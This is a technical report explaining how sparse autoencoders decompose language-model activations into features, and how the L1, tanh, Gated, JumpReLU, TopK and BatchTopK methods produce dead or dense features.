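# Sparsity penalties and dead or dense features in sparse autoencoders trained on limited data

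## How a sparse autoencoder turns activations into features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network with one hidden layer that researchers use to study a larger network. It takes the larger network's activations, the numbers computed at some internal point, and rewrites them as a sum of a few learned directions chosen from thousands or millions. A feature is one hidden unit of the SAE together with the direction it adds to the sum. Ideally, each feature represents one concept, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge. But training often produces some features that never switch on (dead features) and others that switch on for a large share of all inputs (dense features). Dense features are hard to tie to any single concept. The best-known training recipes come from runs on billions of examples, and how well they work with far fewer is an open question.

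### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers (a vector) for each token, called the activation. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a transformer, the standard type of language model, with one layer and 512 neurons, so each token's activation was a vector of 512 numbers, one per neuron.

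A single neuron usually responds to several unrelated properties of the input, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. One neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In the vision model Inception v1, one neuron responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) first stated it in full, starting from the idea that a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations. (The paper calls these concepts features too; this report uses "underlying concept" to distinguish them from the hidden units of an SAE.) A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number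 of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Using those extra directions causes what the paper calls interference, in which the presence of one concept makes others with overlapping directions appear slightly present as well. Interference does little harm when each concept is rare, because overlapping concepts seldom occur together and a nonlinear step can remove the small false readings.

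"Toy Models of Superposition" describes a small network trained to represent five synthetic concepts of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time (80% sparsity), it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% sparsity it kept all five, as a pentagon. The paper warns that it is very unclear how much of this generalises to real networks.

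*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), adopts a definition of superposition that requires the concepts' directions to overlap and a single decoder to recover every concept's value to a stated accuracy. Under this definition, a polysemantic neuron does not by itself show superposition. If two concepts lie on perpendicular directions rotated 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both concepts, but the directions don't overlap and no information is lost. According to the survey, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in trained models comes from superposition.

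Bricken and colleagues found one of those other causes when they trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic, because a polysemantic neuron can give a lower prediction loss. Suppose text comes in four equally common contexts, each with its own correct next token, and the model has a single on/off neuron. If the neuron fires for one context, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69.

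Neurons are the wrong unit of analysis, so researchers look for features as directions in activation space instead. Older tools such as principal component analysis return at most n directions for n dimensions, which is too few if superposition holds, because the model then represents more than n features.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into feature values f, and the decoder turns the feature values into a reconstruction x̂. In the form that Bricken and colleagues used,

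$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d .$$

The encoder matrix W_e has one row per feature, and multiplying it by the activation x measures how far x points along each row. The encoder bias b_e shifts each result, and the ReLU then replaces negative numbers with zero, so a negative bias sets a threshold that the product must exceed for the feature to fire. Each column of the decoder matrix W_d is the direction that one feature contributes, here with length 1. The decoder bias b_d is an offset shared by all inputs, which the SAE subtracts at the start and adds back at the end. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), the Anthropic team's follow-up on a production model, dropped the subtraction but kept the rest of the structure.

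Training adjusts the matrices and biases to minimise a loss with two parts, averaged over the training set:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. S(f) is the sparsity term, which grows as more features fire or as their values increase. In the basic method, it is the L1 norm, the sum of the feature values. The coefficient λ sets the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity.

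Both parts are necessary, but even with both, a low loss is weak evidence that the features mean anything. In the OpenAI study *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out that reconstruction becomes trivial once the number of active features approaches the dimension of the activation. They add that, at the opposite extreme, an infinitely wide SAE with exactly one active feature per input could reconstruct perfectly by giving every possible direction its own feature, but it would have no structure worth studying.

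### One forward pass by hand

Suppose an SAE with three features receives the two-dimensional activation x = (2, 0). The decoder directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8), each of length 1. The encoder is the decoder's transpose, so each feature has the same encoder and decoder direction. Every encoder bias is −0.5 and the decoder bias is zero.

| Feature | Direction | Product with x | After the bias | After the ReLU |
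|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | (−0.6, −0.8) | −1.2 | −1.7 | 0 |

The feature values are (1.5, 0, 0). The decoder multiplies the first direction by 1.5 and adds nothing else, which gives a reconstruction of (1.5, 0). The squared error is (2 − 1.5)² + 0² = 0.25, and an L1 term would add 1.5λ to the loss.

The bias of −0.5 caused all of the error here, but it also keeps faint overlaps from activating a feature. If the input were (2, 0.3), the second feature's value would be 0.3 before the bias and −0.2 after it, so the feature would stay inactive.

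If the first and third underlying concepts are both present at strength 2, the activation is 2(1, 0) + 2(−0.6, −0.8) = (0.8, −1.6). Features 1 and 3 both fire, but each has a value of only 0.3 because the two directions partly cancel. The reconstruction is (0.12, −0.24), and the squared error rises to about 2.31. Shi and colleagues give a more extreme case, with three directions spaced evenly around a circle. A single active concept is recovered exactly, but all three at equal strength sum to zero, which no decoder can distinguish from an empty input, so the method depends on few concepts being present at once.

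In real SAEs, a feature's encoder and decoder vectors seldom match as they do in this example. Bricken and colleagues found that features with similar decoder directions had encoder rows that pointed further apart, which makes each feature less likely to activate when only the other is present. In a replication published alongside their paper, outside researcher Neel Nanda measured a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a feature's encoder and decoder vectors.

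### Firing rate, L0, and dead and dense features

L0 is the number of features active on an input. It was 1 in the first pass above and 2 in the case with two concepts, but papers usually report an average over many inputs. A feature's firing rate, which many papers call "density" or "frequency", is the share of inputs in a stated corpus on which its value is above zero. Average L0 is the sum of all the features' firing rates. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet with fewer than 300 features active on an average token. Their smallest SAE had 1,048,576 features, so its mean firing rate was below 0.03%. A feature that fires on 10% of tokens adds as much to average L0 as a thousand features that each fire on one token in 10,000.

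A dead feature does not fire on any input in a stated window of data. Templeton and colleagues used a window of 10 million tokens and found that roughly 2% of features were dead in their SAE with about 1 million features, 35% in the one with 4 million, and 65% in the one with 34 million. Gao and colleagues adopted the same window.

Ultralow-density features are nearly dead, firing about once in ten million tokens, and are usually uninterpretable. Of the 4,096 features in Bricken and colleagues' main SAE, 168 never fired over 100 million examples, and another 292 fired on fewer than one example in a million and looked odd in other ways.

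Whether a feature counts as dead depends on how many tokens are checked. A feature that fires on average once in 10 million tokens has about a 37% chance of not firing in a 10-million-token window, if its firings are independent. It would almost certainly fire in a window ten times longer. A count of dead features therefore means little without the window length. The count can also miss most of the wasted features, because some fire too rarely to be useful but are not dead. Nanda found no dead features in his replication, but more than half of his features were in a rare cluster, which he defined as firing on less than one token in 10,000.

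Dense features are at the other extreme. In this report, the term means features that fire on more than 10% of tokens, unless a study uses a different threshold.

### Reading a histogram of firing rates

Feature firing rates in one SAE can span six or seven powers of ten. A histogram with a linear axis would put nearly all features in the first bar, so researchers plot the base-10 logarithm of the firing rate. Each unit to the right on this axis is a tenfold increase in firing rate, and the height of a bar is the number of features in that range.

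| Position on the axis | The feature fires on | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| −7 | one token in ten million | ultralow-density |
| −6 to −3 | one token in a million to one in a thousand | typical of the features that Bricken and colleagues studied |
| −1 to 0 | one token in ten, up to every token | dense |
| not on the axis | no token in the sample | dead |

Dead features never fire, and a log-scale histogram of firing frequency leaves them out because zero has no logarithm. They need to be counted separately, since the histogram can look normal even when most of the SAE's features are dead.

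Bricken and colleagues show a typical plot with two humps, one near 10⁻⁷ and one near 10⁻⁵. Almost all the features they looked at in the right-hand hump were interpretable and almost none in the left-hand one were, though they call this evidence anecdotal. They use such a plot to see how many features are in the right-hand hump and how rare the rarest of those are. In SAEs with many features and a large L1 coefficient, the humps can overlap, and they then separate them using other statistics, such as the encoder bias. They call the right-hand hump the "high density cluster", which can be confusing because its features fire on about one token in 100,000, far too few to be dense in the sense above.

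A feature's firing rate depends on the text it is measured on, so two rates are comparable only if they come from the same kind of text. Bricken and colleagues examined a feature that responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of their training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires, so its firing rate on the training data can be at most about 0.16%. With the same weights, the feature could well pass the 10% threshold on a collection of Arabic newspapers and might look dead on a set of English court rulings.

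### Monosemanticity and the auto-interpretability score

A feature is monosemantic if it responds to only one concept. Testing this requires checking weak activations as well as strong ones, because many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to one concept when only their strongest activations are examined. For the Arabic feature, Arabic text accounts for 98% of the strongest activations but 25% of the weakest.

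Auto-interpretability scoring checks many features without a human reader. A language model reads passages on which a feature fires and writes an explanation. It then uses only that explanation to predict the feature's activations in new text, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. An overly broad explanation can still score well. Gao and colleagues describe a feature for "don't stop" and "can't stop" where an explanation covering every "stop" appeared to fit.

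### From sparse coding to billions of tokens

Sparse autoencoders build on sparse coding, which represents each piece of data as a combination of a few elements from a learned dictionary. Olshausen and Field described it in 1996. Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* applied the idea to superposition soon after the toy-model paper. Researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, built artificial activations from known directions, twice as many as there were dimensions, and trained a one-layer autoencoder with an L1 penalty on them. The decoder columns came close to the true directions, provided the penalty was neither too weak nor too strong. The first results on a small language model looked different enough from the toy data that the researchers called for more experiments.

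In 2023 Cunningham and colleagues, and then Bricken and colleagues, found interpretable features in language models. A year later Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. The researcher chooses how many features an SAE has, as Shi and colleagues stress, so the 16 million figure doesn't measure how many concepts GPT-4 represents.

Bricken and colleagues ran their model on 40 million passages, took 250 tokens from each, and shuffled the resulting 10 billion activations so that every batch mixed many texts. They trained the autoencoder on just over 8 billion of these, using each once. They report that more data made the features subjectively sharper and that avoiding repeats was important for good results. Both observations come from practice, and no published experiment isolates either effect. Templeton and colleagues also trained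 for a single epoch, meaning one full pass over the data.

A concept that occurs on one token in 100,000 appears about 80,000 times in the Anthropic run's 8 billion tokens, but only about ten times in one million. With 512-dimensional activations, each feature has 512 encoder weights, 512 decoder weights and a bias, so about ten examples have to determine more than a thousand parameters. Matching the length of the Anthropic run with one million activations would take over 8,000 epochs and would add no distinct examples. The data is even less varied if many of the tokens come from the same few passages. Bricken and colleagues list repeated epochs and too many tokens per passage among the factors that affect how many features die.

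## How sparsity penalties and constraints work

The sparsity term in the loss is meant to limit how many features fire. Gradient descent can't minimise that count, L0, directly, because a tiny change to a weight almost always leaves the count unchanged, which makes its gradient zero nearly everywhere. Researchers instead penalise a smoother quantity, estimate a gradient for L0, or cap L0 without adding a sparsity term to the loss.

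### The L1 penalty and shrinkage

The original method uses the L1 norm, S(f) = Σ fᵢ, as a smoother substitute for the number of active features. The gradient of λS(f) with respect to an active feature's value is λ, whether the value is 0.1 or 10. The penalty therefore pushes all active values down at the same rate, and those that contribute little to the reconstruction reach zero.

On its own, the L1 penalty can be lowered without making the features sparser. Halving every feature value and doubling the length of every decoder direction halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction and L0 unchanged. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length of every decoder direction at 1. Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic later multiplied each feature value in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction, so that this rescaling no longer changes the penalty, as Rajamanoharan,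 Lieberum and colleagues explain in *Jumping Ahead* (2024).

Neither repair touches the main side effect, which follows from a short calculation. Take one feature with a decoder direction of length 1 and a true size of g on some input, and suppose that no other feature overlaps with it. The SAE does best by choosing the value f ≥ 0 that minimises

$$(g - f)^2 + \lambda f .$$

The derivative is −2(g − f) + λ, which is zero at f = g − λ/2. If g is below λ/2, the derivative is positive for every f ≥ 0, so the minimum is at f = 0. Together,

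$$f = \max\!\left(0,\; g - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right).$$

The sparsity penalty reduces every feature's value by the same amount, λ/2, which researchers call shrinkage. Weak features therefore lose a larger share of their value, and the weakest fall to zero. With λ = 1, a true value of 2 becomes 1.5, and a true value of 0.4 becomes 0. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a true value of 1, which becomes 0.5 with the same λ.

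How often the concept occurs doesn't change the result. If it is present on a share p of inputs, the average loss is p times the expression above, and its minimum is at the same point. In this idealised case, L1 removes weak activations of common and rare concepts alike. Removing some of them is useful, since weak activations are often false positives, as most were for the Arabic feature. But L1 also removes true activations of the same size. The cutoff λ/2 is in the same units as the activations, so a coefficient copied from another paper can erase different features unless both projects scale their activations the same way.

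Two groups measured shrinkage in trained SAEs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues computed a ratio γ that equals 1 when reconstructions are the right size on average and falls below 1 when they are too small. For L1 SAEs trained on the neurons of a one-layer language model, γ was below 1 and fell further as λ increased. Gao and colleagues froze the decoder and the set of active features on each input, then re-optimised only the feature values. In L1-trained SAEs the values rose on average, as expected if the penalty had shrunk them.

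### A penalty that levels off

If the trouble with L1 is that it keeps charging for size after a feature is clearly on, an obvious remedy is a penalty that levels off. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes, describes one based on the hyperbolic tangent:

$$\lambda S(f) = \sum_i \frac{A}{B}\tanh(B f_i), \qquad \text{with gradient } \frac{A}{\cosh^2(B f_i)} .$$

Near zero the gradient is A, so the penalty pushes a barely active feature toward zero as strongly as L1 with λ = A would. As the feature's value grows, the gradient shrinks toward zero and the feature's total penalty approaches a maximum of A/B. With A = 1 and B = 2, a feature with a value of 2 has a gradient of about 0.001 and a penalty of about 0.5, so the penalty barely shrinks it.

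At the same L0, SAEs trained with the tanh penalty preserved more of the language model's performance than L1 SAEs did, often by a wide margin. But their features were much harder to interpret, which the team traced to a large number of high-frequency features, the most frequent of which fired on over 10% of inputs. Varying A and B over a wide range didn't fix the problem, nor did several changes to the architecture, so the team set the penalty aside.

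Penalties that level off may lead to dense features partly because they penalise strong activations less than L1 does. A feature that fires on half of all tokens with an average value of 3 incurs a penalty of 1.5 per token under L1 with λ = 1, but at most 0.25 under the tanh penalty above. Anthropic considered a theory along these lines, that L1 works partly because it penalises strong activations. If the simplest form of this theory were right, a strong enough tanh penalty should eliminate the dense features, but it did not. There is therefore still no agreed explanation for the observed link between levelling off and density.

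### Gated SAEs

The ReLU encoder uses one number for two jobs. Whether the number is above zero determines if the feature fires, and its size determines how much the feature contributes. L1 is useful for the decision to fire but distorts the size. The Gated SAE, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced, splits the jobs between a gate and a magnitude:

$$f = \mathbb{1}\big[\pi_{\text{gate}}(x) > 0\big] \odot \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{mag}}(x - b_d) + b_{\text{mag}}\big), \qquad \pi_{\text{gate}}(x) = W_{\text{gate}}(x - b_d) + b_{\text{gate}} .$$

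The first factor is 1 or 0 for each feature, and ⊙ multiplies the two factors feature by feature. Each row of W_mag is the matching row of W_gate times a learned positive number, so the split adds only two parameters per feature.

A step from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, so the gate needs a training signal of its own. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_{\text{gate}}) \rVert_1 + \lVert x - \hat{x}_{\text{frozen}}(\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_{\text{gate}})) \rVert_2^2 .$$

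The L1 term now falls on the positive part of the gate's values, before the step function. By itself it would push them all to zero, so the last term rewards gate values from which the decoder could reconstruct the activation. That term uses a frozen copy of the decoder, which keeps the shrunken gate values from influencing the real one. When the researchers unfroze the copy, performance fell. Running the decoder twice increases the compute for each training step by about 50%, although generating the activations often takes much of the total time.

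Gated SAEs removed the shrinkage, with γ close to 1, but this accounted for only a small part of their advantage. To measure that part, the researchers froze the encoder and decoder directions of a trained L1 SAE and learned only a new scale and shift for each feature. This corrected the activation sizes, but most of the gap to the Gated SAE remained. The re-optimisation test by Gao and colleagues also closed only part of the gap between L1 SAEs and their own method. L1 evidently affects which directions an SAE learns and which features it selects, so correcting the values after training can't fully undo its effects.

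### JumpReLU and a penalty on the count

With its tied weights, a Gated SAE is mathematically the same as an ordinary encoder with a different activation function, the JumpReLU:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here z is the pre-activation, the encoder's output before the activation function, and each feature has its own positive threshold θ. In the earlier forward pass, a bias of −0.5 kept features from firing on faint overlaps but reduced a true value of 2 to 1.5. With a threshold of 0.5 and no bias, the feature would have the correct value of 2 and would stay off for a faint overlap of 0.3.

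In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs of this kind with a penalty on L0 itself, equal to λ times the number of active features. For the single feature of size g, keeping it at full size now adds λ to the loss, and dropping it adds g². Keeping the feature therefore gives a lower loss when g is above √λ. The table compares the best value under three penalties, with λ = 0.5 for the L0 penalty so that a strong feature is penalized as much as under the tanh penalty.

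| True size | L1, λ = 1 | tanh, A = 1, B = 2 | L0, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | about 0.96 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | about 2 | 2 |

An L0 penalty removes shrinkage, but weak features still vanish. Any price on firing has a size below which a feature isn't worth having.

Training the thresholds takes a trick, because both the penalty and the JumpReLU change abruptly at θ. On a single input, a small move in θ almost always changes nothing. Averaged over many inputs, though, the loss varies smoothly, since each small move in θ switches the feature off (or on) for a few inputs near the threshold. The gradient of the average loss is

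$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[I_i \mid \pi_i = \theta_i\big] - \lambda\Big)\, p_i(\theta_i), \qquad I_i = 2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}) .$$

Here πᵢ is the feature's pre-activation, dᵢ is its decoder direction, and Iᵢ is the reconstruction error added by dropping the feature on an input right at the threshold. Dropping the feature also reduces the sparsity penalty by λ. The density pᵢ(θᵢ) measures how many inputs lie near the threshold. Training lowers the threshold when the added error is larger than λ and raises it when the error is smaller.

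To estimate this, the researchers replace the missing derivatives with substitutes during the backward pass, which is called straight-through estimation. In a window of width ε around the threshold, the substitute derivative with respect to θ is −1/ε for the count and −θ/ε for the JumpReLU. Both are zero outside the window. The estimates are noisy if the window is narrow and biased if it is wide. The researchers chose ε = 0.001, with activations scaled to a standard size.

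A window this narrow could be a problem when data are scarce. If a feature's pre-activations have a density of 0.1 at its threshold, about one input in 10,000 falls in the window. The 8 billion tokens the researchers used would contain about 800,000 such inputs, whereas a million activations would contain about 100. Repeated passes over the data may help somewhat, because different inputs fall in the window as the weights change. The published comparisons of JumpReLU with other methods don't test this.

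The L0 penalty gives a gradient only to the thresholds. The encoder and decoder weights learn only from reconstruction error, so nothing in the loss directly discourages them from learning directions useful on a large share of inputs. In SAEs with 131,000 features on the language model Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found more features firing on over 10% of tokens with JumpReLU than with Gated SAEs. These were always less than 0.06% of all features, or at most about 79, but 79 features firing on a tenth of tokens would add about 8 to an average L0 that was under 100. The Gated SAEs had about as many features firing on over 1% of tokens as the JumpReLU SAEs, and considerably more at high L0.

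### TopK and BatchTopK

The third approach drops the penalty. The TopK SAE, which Gao and colleagues adapted from earlier work by Makhzani and Frey, keeps the k largest pre-activations on each input and sets the rest to zero:

$$f = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_e(x - b_d)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 .$$

The researcher sets L0 by choosing k, so there is no sparsity coefficient to tune. No penalty pushes the surviving values towards zero, and when the team re-optimised them, they did not tend to rise. Gradients flow only through the k selected features, so a feature that is never selected gets no gradient from this loss. The team added an auxiliary loss to revive such features.

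TopK has the drawback of using exactly k features on every input, regardless of how much there is to represent. The learned features can also overfit to the value of k. As the team allowed more features at test time than the k used in training, reconstruction improved slightly and then became substantially worse. Adding a second reconstruction loss with four times as many active features, weighted by one eighth, fixed this but slightly reduced performance at the original k.

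Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) relaxed the limit in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* by applying it to the whole batch instead of each input. In a batch of n inputs, BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest pre-activations. Suppose k = 1 and a batch has two tokens. The first has values of 3, 2 and 0.1 on three features with perpendicular directions, and the second has 0.4, 0.2 and 0. TopK keeps the 3 and the 0.4, and the total squared error is 2² + 0.1² + 0.2² = 4.05. BatchTopK keeps the 3 and the 2, with an error of 0.1² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.21. The average L0 is 1 in both cases, but BatchTopK gets the lower error by keeping two features for the first token and none for the second. BatchTopK still drops weak features, but it compares them with the rest of the batch.

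Bussmann and colleagues found that the number of active features per input in a trained BatchTopK SAE ranged from one to more than 80. Many of the inputs with very few active features were beginning-of-text markers, which carry little information.

After training, a BatchTopK SAE switches to a fixed threshold so that a feature's value doesn't depend on which other texts are in the batch. The threshold is the smallest activation kept in each batch, averaged over many batches. The SAE is then a JumpReLU SAE with one threshold shared by all features. The average number of active features is no longer guaranteed to be k, and it can drift on text unlike the training data.

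### What each method controls

| Method | What the researcher sets | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | a price per unit of activation | total activation size |
| tanh | a price that levels off for strong activations | mainly the number active, on average |
| Gated | a price per unit of gate value | size of the gate values, with magnitudes left free |
| JumpReLU with L0 penalty | a price per active feature | the number active, on average |
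| TopK | k | the number active on each input |
| BatchTopK | k | the number active in each training batch |

In methods that use a sparsity penalty, L0 results from training and is not set in advance, so reaching a particular L0 usually means training several SAEs with different penalty coefficients. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also describe a version of JumpReLU training that targets a chosen L0 by penalising the squared relative distance from it, λ(L0/L0_target − 1)².

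None of these methods fixes the firing rate of an individual feature. A limit on L0 constrains only the average rate across all features, so an SAE can meet it with a few features that fire constantly and many that never fire. The average rate is L0 divided by the number of features, so at the same L0, features in a smaller SAE fire more often on average and are closer to being dense. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) describes a BatchTopK SAE with k = 64 and 1,024 features, trained for 50 epochs on activations from a network that generates drug-like molecules. Its average firing rate during training is 6.25%, so a feature needs to fire only 1.6 times as often as the average to pass 10%.

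### Comparisons at equal L0

Allowing more active features nearly always improves reconstruction, so researchers compare methods at the same L0. They measure either the reconstruction error or how well the language model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation. The second is often reported as "loss recovered", which is 100% for a perfect reconstruction and 0% when zeros replace the activation. High scores are easy to get, even when the reconstruction makes the model much worse at predicting text. The largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 scored 98.2%, but with its reconstructions GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of the compute.

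The 2024 methods all outperformed their baseline, the L1 SAE of 2023. Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared Gated and L1 SAEs on a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, giving the L1 SAEs 50% more features to match training compute. At many of the sites they tested, the Gated SAEs achieved the same loss recovered with half the L0. Gao and colleagues found that with 32,768 features, TopK was clearly better than L1 and about level with Gated. Its lead over L1 grew with the number of features.

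The L1 penalty underperforms partly because it leaves many weak activations that raise L0 but add little to the reconstruction. Gao and colleagues found that training with a low L1 coefficient and removing the weak activations afterwards sometimes worked better than training with a higher coefficient.

The differences among the newer methods are smaller and less consistent. On Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found JumpReLU consistently better than Gated and equal to or slightly better than TopK. Bussmann and colleagues then found that BatchTopK beat TopK on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, and beat JumpReLU in every comparison on GPT-2 Small. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at every L0 they tried, but it preserved the model's predictions better only at k = 16, the lowest. They trained on 1 billion tokens, while the JumpReLU paper used 8 billion.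 They also note that JumpReLU's L0 is hard to set exactly, so some earlier comparisons used SAEs with noticeably different L0.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 SAEs of seven types on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M for a larger benchmark, *SAEBench*. One type, p-annealing, starts from an L1 penalty and gradually makes it more like a count of active features. Another, the Matryoshka SAE, reconstructs the activation several times using nested subsets of its features, which encourages general concepts in the smallest subset. Below an L0 of 100, BatchTopK had the best loss recovered, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and L1. Between 100 and 500, most of the gaps nearly closed, but p-annealing and L1 still recovered less.

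That ranking differed on other measures. Matryoshka SAEs were in the lower half for reconstruction but did best on five of the eight benchmark measures, mostly tests of whether separate concepts end up in separate features. L1 SAEs with an L0 above 200 did best when a single feature had to identify a labelled concept. Karvonen and colleagues also evaluated TopK and L1 SAEs at several points during training and found that many measures reached most of their final level within the first 50 million of 500 million tokens. They caution that small numerical gains after that point may still matter. This result concerns the length of training on fresh text and does not cover repeated training on a small dataset.

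With a real language model, nobody knows the correct features, so good reconstruction might come from the wrong ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, avoided this problem by generating artificial activations from 16,384 known concepts in 768 dimensions. They adjusted the L1 and JumpReLU coefficients automatically during training to hit each target L0, which makes the comparison cleaner than those of 2024. JumpReLU and BatchTopK performed almost identically. Matching Pursuit SAEs pick features one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next. They had the best reconstruction but recovered the true concepts poorly. As the concepts' directions overlapped more, their reconstruction improved while their features got worse, a sign that they were fitting the overlap. In one setting, where the strength of each concept varied widely from input to input,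 L1 SAEs did better than their reputation and had the decoder directions closest to the true ones.

By 2025, BatchTopK and JumpReLU had become the standard choices. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) describe both as state of the art. They also show that comparisons at equal L0 can favour an SAE with wrong features over a correct one. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK for every SAE it reports, and *VFUSE* (2026), a study of viral and venom proteins, uses it for its SAE. L1 is now used mainly as a baseline. It is one of five methods in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), each trained at seven levels of L0, and L1 SAEs are among the 252 from the SAEBench collection that *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) re-examines.

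## Why features go dead

A feature that never fires gets no gradient, so most dead features will not recover with further training. These include the 65% of features that were dead in Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE.

### Why a dead feature stays dead

Write the pre-activation of feature i as zᵢ = wᵢ · (x − b_d) + bᵢ, where wᵢ is the feature's encoder row and bᵢ its encoder bias. The feature's value is fᵢ = ReLU(zᵢ). By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss on one input with respect to the encoder row is

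$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial f_i}\;\mathbb{1}[z_i > 0]\;(x - b_d).$$

The middle factor is the slope of the ReLU, which is 1 if the feature fires and 0 if it doesn't. An input on which the feature doesn't fire therefore adds nothing to the average, however large the reconstruction error. If the feature fires on no training input, the encoder row gets no gradient at all. The gradient for bᵢ contains the same factor, so it is also zero, as is the gradient for the decoder direction, −2fᵢ(x − x̂), because fᵢ is zero.

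Only a change in a parameter that a dead feature shares with others can reactivate it. In the original design, this parameter is the decoder bias b_d. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs don't subtract b_d, so zᵢ depends only on the feature's own weights and on activations that never change. Once a ReLU feature in such an SAE is inactive on the whole training set, the gradient of the basic loss can't reactivate it.

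Live features, meanwhile, keep moving, so deaths accumulate. Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) studied this asymmetry in ordinary neural networks in *Maxwell's Demon at Work*. Each noisy training step can push a live unit into the region where it never fires, but a dead unit doesn't move and so can't return. They trained small networks on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. When they kept only the random part of the training gradient, about as many units died as in normal training. Far fewer died when they used Gaussian noise, which also moves the weights of dead units. Dead units are probably even less likely to recover in an SAE, because its inputs come from a frozen model. In a deep network, the earlier layers keep changing and can shift a dead unit's inputs.

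### Death by ReLU and death by TopK

A feature can go dead in two ways, which Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) call dead-by-ReLU and dead-by-TopK in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*. The table shows pre-activations for a TopK SAE with k = 1.

| Feature | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6 | 4 | fires on every input |
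| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | dead by TopK |
| C | −1 | −2 | −0.5 | dead by ReLU |

Feature C's pre-activation is always negative, so the feature would be dead in any SAE with a ReLU. Feature B's pre-activation is always positive, so the feature would be alive in a ReLU SAE, but in this TopK SAE it never ranks among the k largest. Neither feature gets a gradient. A JumpReLU SAE has a similar problem with features whose pre-activations never reach their threshold.

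An ultralow-density feature does fire and get a gradient, but very rarely. A feature that fires once in ten million tokens would get a gradient from about 800 of the 8 billion activations in the Anthropic run. With a training set of one million activations, it would have about a 10% chance of getting any gradient.

The cutoff between dead and nearly dead features varies by study. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that dead features became more common in BatchTopK SAEs, and especially in Matryoshka SAEs, when L0 was as low as 15. On closer inspection, these features still fired occasionally, but far less often than once per detection window. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives 0.01% of inputs as an example cutoff for dead features but advises adjusting it to the setting. In the first Anthropic SAEs, that cutoff would class most features in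 the interpretable hump near 10⁻⁵ as dead.

### A constant offset in the activations

Simon and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with the same settings on many models. Almost no features were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Within the protein model ESM3, the share of dead features ranged from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones. Since the settings were the same, these differences had to come from the activations.

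In the layers with many dead features, a few dimensions had large values that barely changed from token to token. Suppose one dimension is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A feature with a weight of +0.01 on the large dimension gets +10 from it on every token, which outweighs the input from all the other dimensions, so the feature always fires. A feature with a weight of −0.01 gets −10 and never fires. Only features with a weight very close to zero on that dimension respond to the content of the input.

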